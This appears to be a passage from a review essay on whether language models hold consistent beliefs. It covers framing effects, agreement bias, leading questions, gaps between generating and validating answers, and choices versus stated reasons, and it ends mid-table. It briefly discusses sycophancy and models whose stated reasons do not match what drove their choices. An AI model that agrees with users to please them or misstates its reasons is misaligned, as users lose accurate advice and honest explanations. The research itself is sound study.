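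Most gaps between the gain and loss wordings shrank when the models could read cards with more information. The extra information may have cleared up a misreading, but there are other possible explanations. Most details on the cards count against the gamble, so they could push models towards the safe option under either wording. The models already chose that option at least 83% of the time under the gain wording, which left more room for an increase under the loss wording. The gap could therefore narrow even if the models remained just as sensitive to the wording. The prompt format also changed, since models with cards picked them first and answered in a second turn.

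GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none. At the higher limits, all six models opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs. That card describes the outcomes as losses, so a model that had just read a loss-worded scenario often read more loss wording.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from one scenario, the outbreak in which 400 people die. They chose the safe option there in 73% and 66% of runs, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The "at least" reading doesn't explain this, because the storm and wildfire scenarios have loss versions of the same form. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest the models may have recognised a famous textbook problem or reacted to the mention of deaths. If the models recognised the problem, their choices are better evidence of what they had read than of how they value the two programmes.

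### Success rates and failure rates

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, used wordings that are much closer to equivalent. In one prompt, a user is considering putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup, which has a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome. The matching prompt gives a 40% chance that it will not have one. The two chances add up to 100%, and the two sentences share a topic because the second only negates the outcome in the first.

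Seven models advised yes, no or uncertain on 240 decisions of this kind, each at four levels of probability. Their advice differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of comparisons, but switched between yes and no in only 0.6%. In 92% of the changes, the failure wording moved the model one step towards caution, from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no.

Random variation between repeats explains little of this. Three of the models also answered more conversational versions of the prompts, three times each. Their advice differed in 7.1% of comparisons between repeats of the same prompt and in 34.3% of comparisons between the two wordings.

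A user who mentions the chance of failure may sound worried, which would be a reason to give more careful advice. The word "not" might also be enough to make the advice more negative. Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. The more successful one replaced both wordings with a sentence that gave the chance of success and the chance of failure, which cut the disagreement to 6.7%. This is a good fix for a company that runs an advice service, but it can't help to decide between the two explanations, because it made the prompts identical and left only ordinary variation between repeats.

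The other remedy kept the two wordings but told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore how the user had phrased them. Their advice still differed between wordings in 22.8% of comparisons, so it is unlikely that the models had simply failed to work out the missing probability.

The prompt gave the startup's chances, so the shift is also little evidence of what the models believed about them. The models changed how much caution they judged those chances to call for. None of the prompts gave the size of the possible gains or losses, so many of the decisions were close, and a small influence could move an answer between "uncertain" and "no". One weak leaning explains a shift of that size as well as two conflicting attitudes would.

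### Frames and reasoning models

Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, but they note that such models appear largely insensitive to gain and loss frames, a finding from Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik's *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026). That study compared 20 models on choices between bets, but its gain and loss versions describe different bets. In one gain version, option A wins 100 with probability 0.33 and option B wins 96 with probability 0.34. A is slightly better because it wins 33 on average, compared with 32.64 for B. The loss version turns the winnings into losses of the same size, which makes A slightly worse.

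Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it switches. Write P_gain(A) and P_loss(A) for how often it chooses A in each version. Then

frame consistency = 1 − average of |P_gain(A) − (1 − P_loss(A))|

A model that always chose A to win and always chose B to lose would score 1. The reasoning models scored well because they mostly chose the bet with the better average, as someone calculating accurately would. The score doesn't measure how they respond to two descriptions of the same outcome.

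The startup study gives more direct but less reassuring evidence. GPT-5 changed its advice in 33.4% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6%, although both reason before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also among the models Ge and colleagues classed as insensitive. It changed its advice less often, in 14.1% of comparisons, on the smaller set of conversational prompts. A model can work out by reasoning which of two bets has the better average, but not whether to back a friend's startup when nobody has said what success would be worth.

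### A vote between A and B

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, report a far larger effect. They asked 82 models from 11 families to vote in two scenarios. Slightly shortened, these are:

- **Scenario A.** Every living person has to pick A or B. You survive if you pick A. You die if you pick B and fewer than half of all people do the same.
- **Scenario B.** If over half of all people pick A, everybody who picked B dies. If over half pick B, nobody dies.

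In both prompts, everyone will also learn the result of the vote, and the model is asked to reply with a single letter. Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of replies to scenario A and 68.8% of replies to scenario B. Mistral's models never chose B in scenario A and always chose it in scenario B, while the rate for DeepSeek's models rose only from 25% to 35%. About a quarter of the Claude models' replies made no clear choice, and the rest all chose A in scenario A and B in scenario B.

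Wang and Zhang present the scenarios as logically equivalent. Setting out what each one states about your own fate shows that they aren't.

| Your vote | Majority | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | You survive | Not stated |
| A | B | You survive | You survive |
| B | A | You die | You die |
| B | B | Not stated | You survive |

In an exact tie, scenario A still promises survival to anyone who picked A, and scenario B promises nothing to anyone.

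Most readers will supply the missing details as Wang and Zhang intend. But a model that relies only on the text has a good reason to pick A in scenario A, because that guarantees its survival. In scenario B, neither vote guarantees survival, and only a majority for B is certain to save the voter.

The prompts also give different hints about how others will vote. If everybody reads scenario B, which presents a majority for B as the way to save everyone, a voter can reasonably expect more people to vote for B. Someone who cares about those people then has more reason to join them. This would hold even if both prompts listed every outcome, because the emphasis of a text that all voters read is evidence about what they will do.

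The two wordings therefore gave the models different information, and it is unknown how much of the 64.5-point shift would remain if the information were the same. The 20 repetitions don't answer this, since they only show that the models respond reliably to these two texts. A better test would state all the outcomes in both prompts and vary which came first.

### Yes and no

People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence or agreement bias. One estimate of the effect is about 10%. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this bias, including GPT-4o, the strongest, using legal texts in English, German and Polish. Braun asked the models, among other questions, whether a contract clause was valid or void, whether they agreed that it was valid, and whether they disagreed that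 it was valid.

Braun concludes that in English the models have a bias towards "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. The main evidence is that they answered "no" to the yes/no questions more often than they chose the second option in the neutral question. But the first option in the neutral question was always the one that corresponded to "yes". If the models favoured whichever option came first, they would have chosen that option too often, and their yes/no answers would then look like a shift towards "no".

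Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions with each other avoids this problem. Let a be the share of texts on which a model says yes to "Do you agree?", and d the share on which it says yes to "Do you disagree?". A model that answers consistently says yes to exactly one of the two for each text, so a + d = 1. A model that tosses a fair coin also has a + d = 1 on average. The lean towards yes is therefore

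(a + d)/2 − 1/2

In Braun's English counts, Llama-3.3-70B has a = 0.38 and d = 0.92. It said yes 65% of the time overall, a lean of 15 percentage points. The other three open models also leaned towards yes, at 60–64%, while GPT-4o hardly leaned at all, at 49%. All five models leaned towards yes in Polish, but they were divided in German.

The same numbers give a minimum rate of outright contradiction. Llama said yes to 38% of one set of questions and 92% of the other, so it must have said yes to both questions on at least 30% of the texts, which means it both agreed and disagreed with the same statement. For the other three open models, the minimum is 20–28%.

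A model can also lean towards no. In the tests on three-way labels described in the previous section, Qwen3.8-27B often rejected both a statement and its negation. Either lean resembles a preference for the letter A more than a view about any particular contract. A tester can ask about both a statement and its negation, and treat a model as having a view on a text only when the two answers are consistent.

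### More and less

If a question has a checkable answer, researchers can see which way a suggestive word shifts a model's errors. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 problems that compare two people's totals, such as hours spent on home maintenance. The model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Some prompts were neutral. Others included a question about whether one person spent more, or a remark that this person often spends more. Further versions used "less" or "equal" instead.

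To measure the drift towards an answer, Shafiei and colleagues divide the number of times a model wrongly gives that answer by the number of times it could have done so:

DirErr(more) = wrong answers of "more" / problems on which "more" is wrong

"More" is the wrong answer on 213 of the 300 problems. With neutral prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still answered "more" on 26% of these (about 55), and the small model Qwen2.5-3B did so on 93% (about 198). Including the word "more" in the prompt generally increased these errors, and including "less" increased wrong answers of "less". The models rarely answered "equal" by mistake after a neutral prompt, but when the prompt included "equal", they did so on up to 94% of the problems where it was wrong. The wording shifted the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than those of the smaller models.

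The problems give the actual amounts, so the added remark about a person's habits is irrelevant, though without those amounts it would be evidence of what the person probably did. Shafiei and colleagues' example, that Person A often spends more, supports the answer "less", because the answer has to describe Person B compared with Person A. If the other prompts followed this pattern, the models shifted towards the word used in the remark and away from the answer the remark implied. A model that confused which person the answer should describe would make the same mistake.

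The models made fewer errors when they wrote out their reasoning first, particularly in free text. They could evidently do at least some of the sums, but their answers shifted when they had to reply with a single word. The shift was persistent and always in the same direction, but there is no reason to think a model believed that Person B spent more. Most likely, it hadn't worked out the answer and relied on a word in the prompt. All six models date from May 2025 or earlier.

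### Questions that suggest an answer

A leading question usually reveals what the person asking thinks. Models trained to please users may agree with that view, a tendency that AI researchers call sycophancy. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tried to separate the effect of suggesting an answer from the effect of giving a reason for it. They tested nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on questions about law, medicine and finance that the models answered without reasoning.

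In one example, a user wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local store has closed, and asks whom to file it against. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues introduce a bias at three levels:

- **Root level:** the question names an option, as in "Is this a consumer question?"
- **Propositional level:** the question itself stays neutral, but comes with a premise that favours an option, such as the user's unhappiness with the store.
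- **Global level:** the prompt gives the premise and then asks whether this is a consumer question.

The models scored 55–62% on the multiple-choice version of the test when the question was neutral and had no premise. The table shows how six of them scored when the bias favoured a wrong answer.

| Model | Root | Propositional | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 85.2% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 54.5% | 68.2% | 56.7% |
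| Gemma 3 4B | 29.3% | 78.4% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.7% | 77.1% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% | 76.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 67.4% | 58.9% |

Naming a wrong option greatly lowered the small models' scores but had little effect on the largest. Adding a premise in that option's favour raised scores slightly in eight of the nine models, compared with naming the option alone. The premises mostly drew attention to facts the models had already read, so they gave a careful reader no reason to change an answer.

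The propositional scores are suspiciously high, since a misleading premise should not make a model more accurate than no premise at all. In the yes/no example that Kim and colleagues print for this level, the question still names the correct answer, "courts", but gives a poor reason for it. If the multiple-choice questions did the same, the models may have scored well because the prompt contained the answer. The comparison between the root and global levels is more reliable because the questions at both levels name the wrong option.

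Some of the effect at the root level may occur because the question itself has changed. Someone who wants to sue a shop has a consumer problem in the ordinary sense, as well as a question about courts, so "Is this a consumer question?" can deserve a yes even if "courts" is the best of the four categories. The categories form a partition only if the reader takes each question to be about the best fit. A tester could check this by asking about each of the four categories separately and counting how often a model, or a lawyer, accepts more than one.

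Echoing the named category can't be the whole explanation, because the models also contradict themselves. In the same example, the answers printed for the root level are "yes" to all four questions: whether this is a courts question, whether it is correct that it is not one, and the same two for "consumer". A model that only echoed the category would answer both times that it is a courts question, but here the model agrees with both the suggestion and its denial. Either a tendency to agree with the user or a general tendency to say yes would produce these answers. To separate the two, a tester could write "My opponent claims that this is a consumer question. Is it?", which still invites a yes but no longer suggests that the user wants one.

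Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes/no version of any text correctly. Each text has about 63 versions, so even a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each one right would get a whole set right only 4% of the time. The average score on the yes/no versions is more informative. At 52–61%, it is barely better than guessing, so these small models often gave no sign of a stable view that the wording could have overridden.

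### Premises that add information

A premise that tells a model something new should change its answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* measures how much the answer changes and whether that depends on how the model got the information. Each item gives a short description of a scene and a statement that may be true of it. The model gives the probability that the statement is true, then does so again in separate requests that add a sentence making the statement more or less likely. The prompt introduces the added sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

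Write p₀ for the first probability, p₊ for the probability after a sentence in favour and p₋ for the probability after a sentence against. The average movement in the right direction is

s = ½[(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½(p₊ − p₋)

On average, the models moved in the right direction in all 15 set-ups, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The set-ups cover models from 4 billion parameters to GPT-6.1 Sol. In 13 of the set-ups, the models moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less when the information came from "someone".

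Unlike the frames in the disease problem, these two wordings are not meant to be equivalent. An unnamed person may be wrong, so a report is weaker evidence than a fact, and a reasonable reader would also change their answer less in response to it. We should expect this shift in the answer from a subject that has degrees of belief and revises them on evidence. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model, which barely distinguished between the two wordings.

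The details fit this account less well. Suppose a model trusts the speaker with probability t and otherwise ignores the report. Its new probability is then

t × (probability if the sentence is a fact) + (1 − t) × p₀

so a report should produce t times the movement that the fact produces, whichever way the sentence points.

| Model | In favour: fact, report | Implied t | Against: fact, report | Implied t |
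|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9, +23.3 | 0.90 | −24.7, −16.5 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4, +4.7 | 0.33 | −25.6, −25.7 | 1.00 |

How much each model discounts a report depends on whether the report supports the statement or counts against it. GPT-6.1 Sol mainly discounts reports against the statement, while OLMo discounts only those in its favour. The two groups contain different sentences, and the claims in one may be easier to doubt, but that is unlikely to make the two models discount opposite groups. Reports also made movement in the wrong direction more common, from 9.2% to 11.7% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo. Discounting alone doesn't explain this increase, because it would never reverse a movement.

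The models may therefore combine a sensible discount for an unknown source with some reaction to the phrase "someone said that", which often introduces a claim the writer doubts. Naming the speaker, as in "The photographer said that", would help to separate the two effects. It should restore most of the movement if the discount is due to the unknown source, but any reaction to the word "said" would remain.

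## Producing, recognising and acting on the same answer

Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still say yes when asked whether it is Canberra. Language models often do the same, and they sometimes produce an answer and then reject it. Tests for these inconsistencies keep the fact the same and vary whether the model has to supply it, judge it or use it.

### Generating and validating

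Researchers call a model a generator when it supplies an answer and a validator when it judges one. Early tests asked a model to judge the answers it had just generated. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) object in *RankAlign* that this covers only answers the model is likely to generate. They compare the model's generator and validator scores across a set of candidate answers, including unlikely and wrong ones.

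For a candidate answer y, the validator's score is the log-odds of "yes" when the prompt asks whether y is correct:

l_V = ln[P(yes) / P(no)]

The generator's score is the log-odds of y itself, measured by its first token, when the prompt asks for an answer:

l_G = ln[P(y) / (1 − P(y))]

The measure of agreement is the correlation between l_G and l_V over all candidates. It is 1 if the two scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Suppose a model completes "A poodle is a kind of" and then judges four completions.

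| Candidate | P(y) | l_G | P(yes) | l_V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| terrier | 0.10 | −2.2 | 0.20 | −1.4 |
| spaniel | 0.05 | −2.9 | 0.30 | −0.8 |
| mammal | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.95 | 2.9 |

Both scores rank "dog" first, so comparing only the top answers would show no gap. But the validator ranks "mammal" second while the generator ranks it last, and the correlation is only 0.26.

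The small model Gemma-2-2B behaved similarly. It answered "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but it gave "mammal" a lower probability as a completion than it gave the answers in hundreds of other examples. Conversely, "fruit" was its most probable completion of "Olives are a kind of", but it wrongly answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

Over all candidates, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76 for categories like these and 0.58 for synonyms, partly because both scores differ between right and wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, it was 0.55 for the categories, 0.33 for synonyms and 0.19 for trivia questions.

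Training can raise the correlation between a model's generator and validator without improving the model's knowledge. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma to rank answers in the same order when validating them as when generating them, the correlation on trivia rose from 0.19 to 0.57. But the share of correct answers that the validator accepted fell from 64% to 40%, and the generator also ranked the correct answers lower.

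### Common and uncommon answers

A low correlation doesn't always indicate inconsistency. Someone who is certain that a poodle is both a dog and a mammal will still say "dog", because that is the more natural reply. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct names for one event, but most people use the first.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, derives a correction from the behaviour of an ideal speaker. Let v be the speaker's probability that y is a correct answer. Asked for a correct answer, the speaker says y only if they take it to be correct, and in that case says it with an average probability of a. Asked for an incorrect answer, the speaker says y only if they take it to be incorrect, and then with an average probability of b. So

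P(y | asked for a correct answer) = v · a

P(y | asked for an incorrect answer) = (1 − v) · b

Dividing the first by the second gives

[v / (1 − v)] · (a / b)

If y is equally common as a reply in both cases, a/b is 1, leaving only the speaker's odds that y is correct. A tester can therefore ask a model for a correct answer and then for an incorrect one, and subtract y's log probability under the second request from its log probability under the first.

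The assumption about a and b is hard to check, and it looks doubtful when a wrong answer is tempting. Most people asked for a wrong capital of Australia would say Sydney rather than Cairns, and their choice has little to do with how often they mention either city.

For Gemma-2-9b, the correction raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.48 on categories and from 0.16 to 0.25 on replies to detailed instructions. A simpler correction, which subtracts the reply's log probability when no question is given, raised the same correlations to 0.50 and 0.44. But on Python problems, the simpler correction lowered a larger Gemma model's correlation from 0.34 to 0.22. Part of the gap therefore comes from how common an answer is, and an uncorrected gap is poor evidence that a model has two different views.

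### Facts at different stages of training

The gap depends partly on how much a model has read about a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this with 150 invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through the paraphrases, they asked the models to supply the answer and to judge right and wrong candidate answers.

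All the models learned to judge candidate answers before they could supply correct ones themselves. At one stage a model could judge candidates well above chance while supplying almost no correct answers. More training mostly closed the gap, though it remained in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts from Wikipedia, the models' ability to supply the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off.

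They also replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models started giving the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but they accepted both when asked to judge them. The new sentences contained no denial of the old fact. Accepting both answers is correct for some facts, since a disease can have two cures, but it would be a mistake for a country's capital.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in large commercial models, using facts from 2002 to 2024 that get different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The wrong candidates were close to the truth, such as a score a few points off. For the most obscure facts, the models could neither supply the answer nor judge candidates. With more coverage they could judge candidates but not reliably supply the answer,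 and for the best-covered facts they could do both. Coverage is only a stand-in for how often a model saw each fact in training, which nobody outside the companies knows.

Guessing complicates the comparison. A model that knows nothing will almost never supply the right score, but it will judge half of the candidates correctly. Suppose a model knows a share g of the facts and guesses about the rest. It supplies g of the answers, and its average accuracy on right and wrong candidates is

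g + (1 − g)/2 = (1 + g)/2

This holds even if its guesses lean towards yes, because it loses on wrong candidates what it gains on right ones. The last column applies the formula to Davidson and colleagues' averages over the three kinds of fact, with the models at low reasoning effort.

| Model | Supplies the answer | Accepts a right candidate | Rejects a wrong candidate | Average accuracy in judging | Expected with guessing |
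|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

On these averages, the models judged candidate answers about as well as they would if they knew only the answers they could produce and guessed on the rest.

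The average hid a gap for NBA games from around 2013, though. GPT-5.4 supplied the right score half of the time, so if it judged those games correctly and guessed on the rest, it would be right 75% of the time. It accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%. Suppose two friends disagree about the score of such a game and one of them is right. If the two verdicts are independent, asking GPT-5.4 about each score separately would settle the dispute correctly about 70% of the time. It would accept both scores 10% of the time and neither 18% of the time.

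More reasoning did not help the models recall facts. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned for longer, the share of answers it supplied rose only from 30% to 31%. When judging candidate answers, it mostly became more likely to agree, accepting 91% of right ones instead of 71% but rejecting only 43% of wrong ones instead of 54%.

A test on the weekly Billboard music chart looked for traces of superseded answers. The models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held the same rank in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from that week's top ten. The effect was strongest one week away and faded by five. This resembles the old and new cures, but a model that had learned the dates imprecisely would make the same mistakes without holding two competing answers.

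### Separate mechanisms in Claude

If supplying and judging an answer use different parts of a model, one could fail while the other works. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude uses different, unconnected mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. The article draws on remarks by Anthropic researcher Josh Batson to *MIT Technology Review*. Batson compares a model that contradicts itself to a book with praise for pizza on one page and for pasta on another, and it would be odd to ask which food the book really prefers.

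The article describes no experiment, so it is hard to judge how complete the separation is. Different mechanisms can also contain the same information. A person uses different skills to say that bananas are yellow and to check the same sentence in print, but we wouldn't infer that they have two beliefs about bananas.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, describes how a model recognises an answer in a list. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. They broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and found one that marked "1945" as a correct answer. Parts of the model that carry information from one place in the text to another then located the marked option and copied its letter.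 When the researchers weakened the feature on "1945" and strengthened it on another option, the model's answer changed.

This mechanism needs an option to mark, so it can't produce "1945" when the prompt has no list. But the marking seems to depend partly on a feature for 1945 as the year the war ended, and a model might use the same knowledge to answer the open question. The two routes could use the same stored fact and differ only in how they retrieve it.

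The training experiments have a similar limit. Unrelated training damaged the models' ability to supply an answer more than their ability to judge it. Separate routes would explain this, but so would a single fading memory, if a memory too weak for recall can still be enough for recognition. Stronger evidence for separate routes would include facts that a model reliably supplies when asked but reliably rejects when judging them, after correction for how common the answers are. The olives may be an example, but that result has not been corrected in this way.

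### Stated probabilities and predicted words

When asked for the chance that a fair die lands on 4, a model will usually answer one sixth. If it applied the same knowledge when predicting the next token of a story that ends with "The die lands on face number", it would give each number from 1 to 6 a probability of about one sixth.

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, compared models' explicit answers about probability with the probabilities implicit in their predictions. A later revision covers ten open models from 2025 and earlier. Llama-3.3-70B's predictions for a single die roll were nearly even. When the story mentioned an earlier roll, which has no bearing on the next one, the model gave the earlier number either a higher or a lower probability than the others.

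The models also assigned unequal probabilities when a prompt described a choice between lettered outcomes and stated that all were equally likely. With two outcomes, where the correct probability is 0.5, Llama gave "A" 0.72 and Gemma 3 27B gave it 0.99. With six, where the correct probability is 0.17, they gave it 0.24 and 0.79.

These results don't show that Gemma believes "A" will happen, because the preference for the first letter seen in multiple-choice tests would produce the same numbers. Predicting how a story continues also differs from estimating a chance, because it depends on writers' habits. The mismatch matters more if someone uses the model to make random choices, for instance to assign patients to two treatments. Whatever it believes, a model that rates the two treatments as equally likely to be chosen and then picks the first 99% of the time has failed at the task.

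In another test, the prompt gave figures for the mental health of hospital staff, 18% of whom work on surgical wards. Burnout affects 8% of surgical staff and 16% of the others, and anxiety affects 13% and 10%. For a member of staff called Sam, whose ward the prompt doesn't give, the chances are

burnout: 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%

anxiety: 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.5%

Llama picked the right figure for anxiety, 11%, from a list and gave it a probability of 99.96%. But when the prompt started the reply by saying Sam was "most likely to suffer from", Llama added "anxiety" with 99.08% probability. It then worked out both chances correctly, but still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

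Llama's error is its choice of condition, not the 99% it put on one word, because a speaker who knows that burnout is likelier should name it every time. The list only required the model to estimate how likely anxiety was, whereas the sentence required it to compare three conditions before writing out any reasoning. The simplest explanation is that Llama gave a hasty answer and then stuck to it. That is a failure of reasoning, and it gives little reason to think the model has a settled belief about Sam either way.

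### Choices and the reasons for them

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared models' choices with the reasons they gave for them. A typical problem offered two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each drug was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model had to pick the drug that would do most for patients over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. Other problems concerned public policies and software. The researchers tested four models, each with and without reasoning, and varied the order of the attributes and options.

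They fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems per subject:

ln[P(A) / (1 − P(A))] = β₀ + Σ_f β_f · d_f

Here d_f is the number of levels by which option A is better than B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight the model seems to give that attribute, judging by its choices. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety and 0.5 for durability, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two on durability, B is one level better on safety, and they tie on adherence. The total is 1.5 + 1.0 − 1.2 = 1.3, so the model should choose A about 79% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so it is the "driver". If the model chooses A but names durability as its reason, the stated reason doesn't match the driver.

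On 100 new problems per subject, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices. The attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. Asking the model separately to score how decisive each attribute was did no better, at 61.3%.

The 61.0% match rate understates how well the models explain their choices. Freedman and Toni took the driver from the choice that the formula predicted. When that prediction is wrong, the driver favours the option that the model rejected, so a model that always names a point in favour of its own choice can't match it. If models do this, their reasons matched in about 61.0/80.4, or 76%, of the cases that the formula predicted correctly.

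In many of the other mismatches, two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. Someone who chose a flat almost equally for its price and its location could fairly mention either. Freedman and Toni also calculated the driver from the model's actual choice. In the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, the named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

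In 314 cases where the named attribute and the driver differed, the researchers removed one or the other from the prompt. Removing the driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. The models did not name attributes at random. When the drugs had an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of their packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

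Freedman and Toni call the result a weak form of "superficial belief", following Schwitzgebel's view that belief consists of stable patterns in behaviour. A model's choices show that it gives efficacy more weight than durability, but its stated priority is sometimes different, so it lacks part of the pattern typical of someone who believes that efficacy matters more. In-between belief is a fair description when this mismatch is stable and the two weights aren't close.

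The model's choice of drug and its stated reason answer different questions, and the second is about the model itself. Together, they don't imply that the model has an in-between belief about which drug is better. People can similarly be sure which of two drugs they prefer but be wrong about why they prefer it.

### Question, route or mixed dispositions

"What is the cure?" has a cell for each possible cure. "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" is coarser, with only two cells, so question-relative belief may explain why a model answers one question and not the other. Hoek's rules and Holguín's best guesses lead to different predictions about which mismatches can occur. In the table, the disease has exactly one cure, and H and J are two candidates.

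| What the model does | Hoek's rules | Best guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts H but can't supply a cure | Allowed | Not expected |
| Supplies H but denies that it is the cure | Not allowed | Allowed if H has a probability below one half |
| Supplies J but accepts H | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Hoek's rules allow an answer to the coarser question without an answer to the finer one, but not the reverse. The opposite is true of best guesses. A cure with a probability of 0.4, like the blue marble in the urn, can be the best guess among several cures but not on the yes/no question. A cure that is more probable than not is the best guess on both questions.

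The models still learning the invented facts are in the first row, so Hoek's account fits them better. Models that gave a new answer but kept accepting the old one are in the third row, at least for facts with only one right answer, and neither account fits them.

The first row is also consistent with fragmentation, and the two explanations are hard to separate because the usual tests change two things at once. "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" is a coarser question than "What is the cure?", and it also gives the model the name, much as seeing "dreamt" would end someone's search for a word ending in "mt". Two more questions would test these changes separately.

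| | Name in the prompt | Name not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One cell per cure | "Which of these four is the cure?" | "What is the cure?" |
| Two cells | "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" | "Does the cure's name begin with H?" |

Once scores are corrected for guessing, a model whose success depends on the question should do well in the bottom row and badly in the top one. A model whose success depends on the retrieval route should do well in the left column and badly in the right one. The second result would justify a row for "sees the name" in one of Elga and Rayo's access tables, if the same split appeared with other facts. Models process tokens rather than letters, so the tester should first check that the model can identify the first letter of a given name.

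Neither result would show a conflict between what the model says and what it does, as there is when the model names release 3 as the faulty one and installs it anyway. To test for such a conflict, the tester could have the model order a treatment from a catalogue of the same four names, with curing the patient as the only aim. Both tasks would then have the same question and the same names. If the model always picked Hoibalbali from the list but always ordered something else, neither the partition nor a missing cue could explain the difference, and the model would be in between believing and not believing that Hoibalbali is the cure.

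## Whether one degree of belief lies behind the answers

A doctor who puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30% may say that the patient probably doesn't have it and still order a test. One degree of belief explains both the statement and the action, because missing the disease would do more harm than a needless test. Some conflicts between a language model's answers may have the same explanation. To check, a tester needs many answers about the same case and a way to tell whether a single probability could explain them all.

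### One number per case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran this test on nine models, including the small Gemma 3 4B and GPT-5.6 Terra. They start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On Schwitzgebel's account, belief also depends on patterns of behaviour, but the believer doesn't have to be rational.

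They took 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out which of them are werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged whether condition A had produced a higher average result than condition B.

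For each case, the model answered 16 prompts separately. It had to give a probability in one, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in another, and the range that contained the probability in a third. The other 13 required decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering.

Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has one degree of belief, z, about each case. Its stated probabilities scatter around z, and its chance of saying yes to decision j depends on z through

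ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = α_j + β_j · ln[z / (1 − z)]

where β_j is positive. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the right-hand side is zero, and the value of z at that point is its cutoff for the decision. With α = 2.77 and β = 2, the cutoff is 0.2. The model then says yes 75% of the time when z is 0.3 and 16% of the time when z is 0.1. Multiplying both α and β by four leaves the cutoff at 0.2 but makes the choice much sharper, with yes 99% of the time at 0.3 and almost never at 0.1.

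The hypothesis explains more than Yalcin's bare definition only because β is restricted. If z could affect each decision in any way, a single number could encode any pattern of answers.

### A threshold, a bet and an error cost

Twelve of the 13 decisions form groups of three that call for the same choice. For one such group in the medical domain, let p be the probability that the patient has the disease.

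| Prompt | What it specifies | Say yes when |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability is at least 20% | p ≥ 0.2 |
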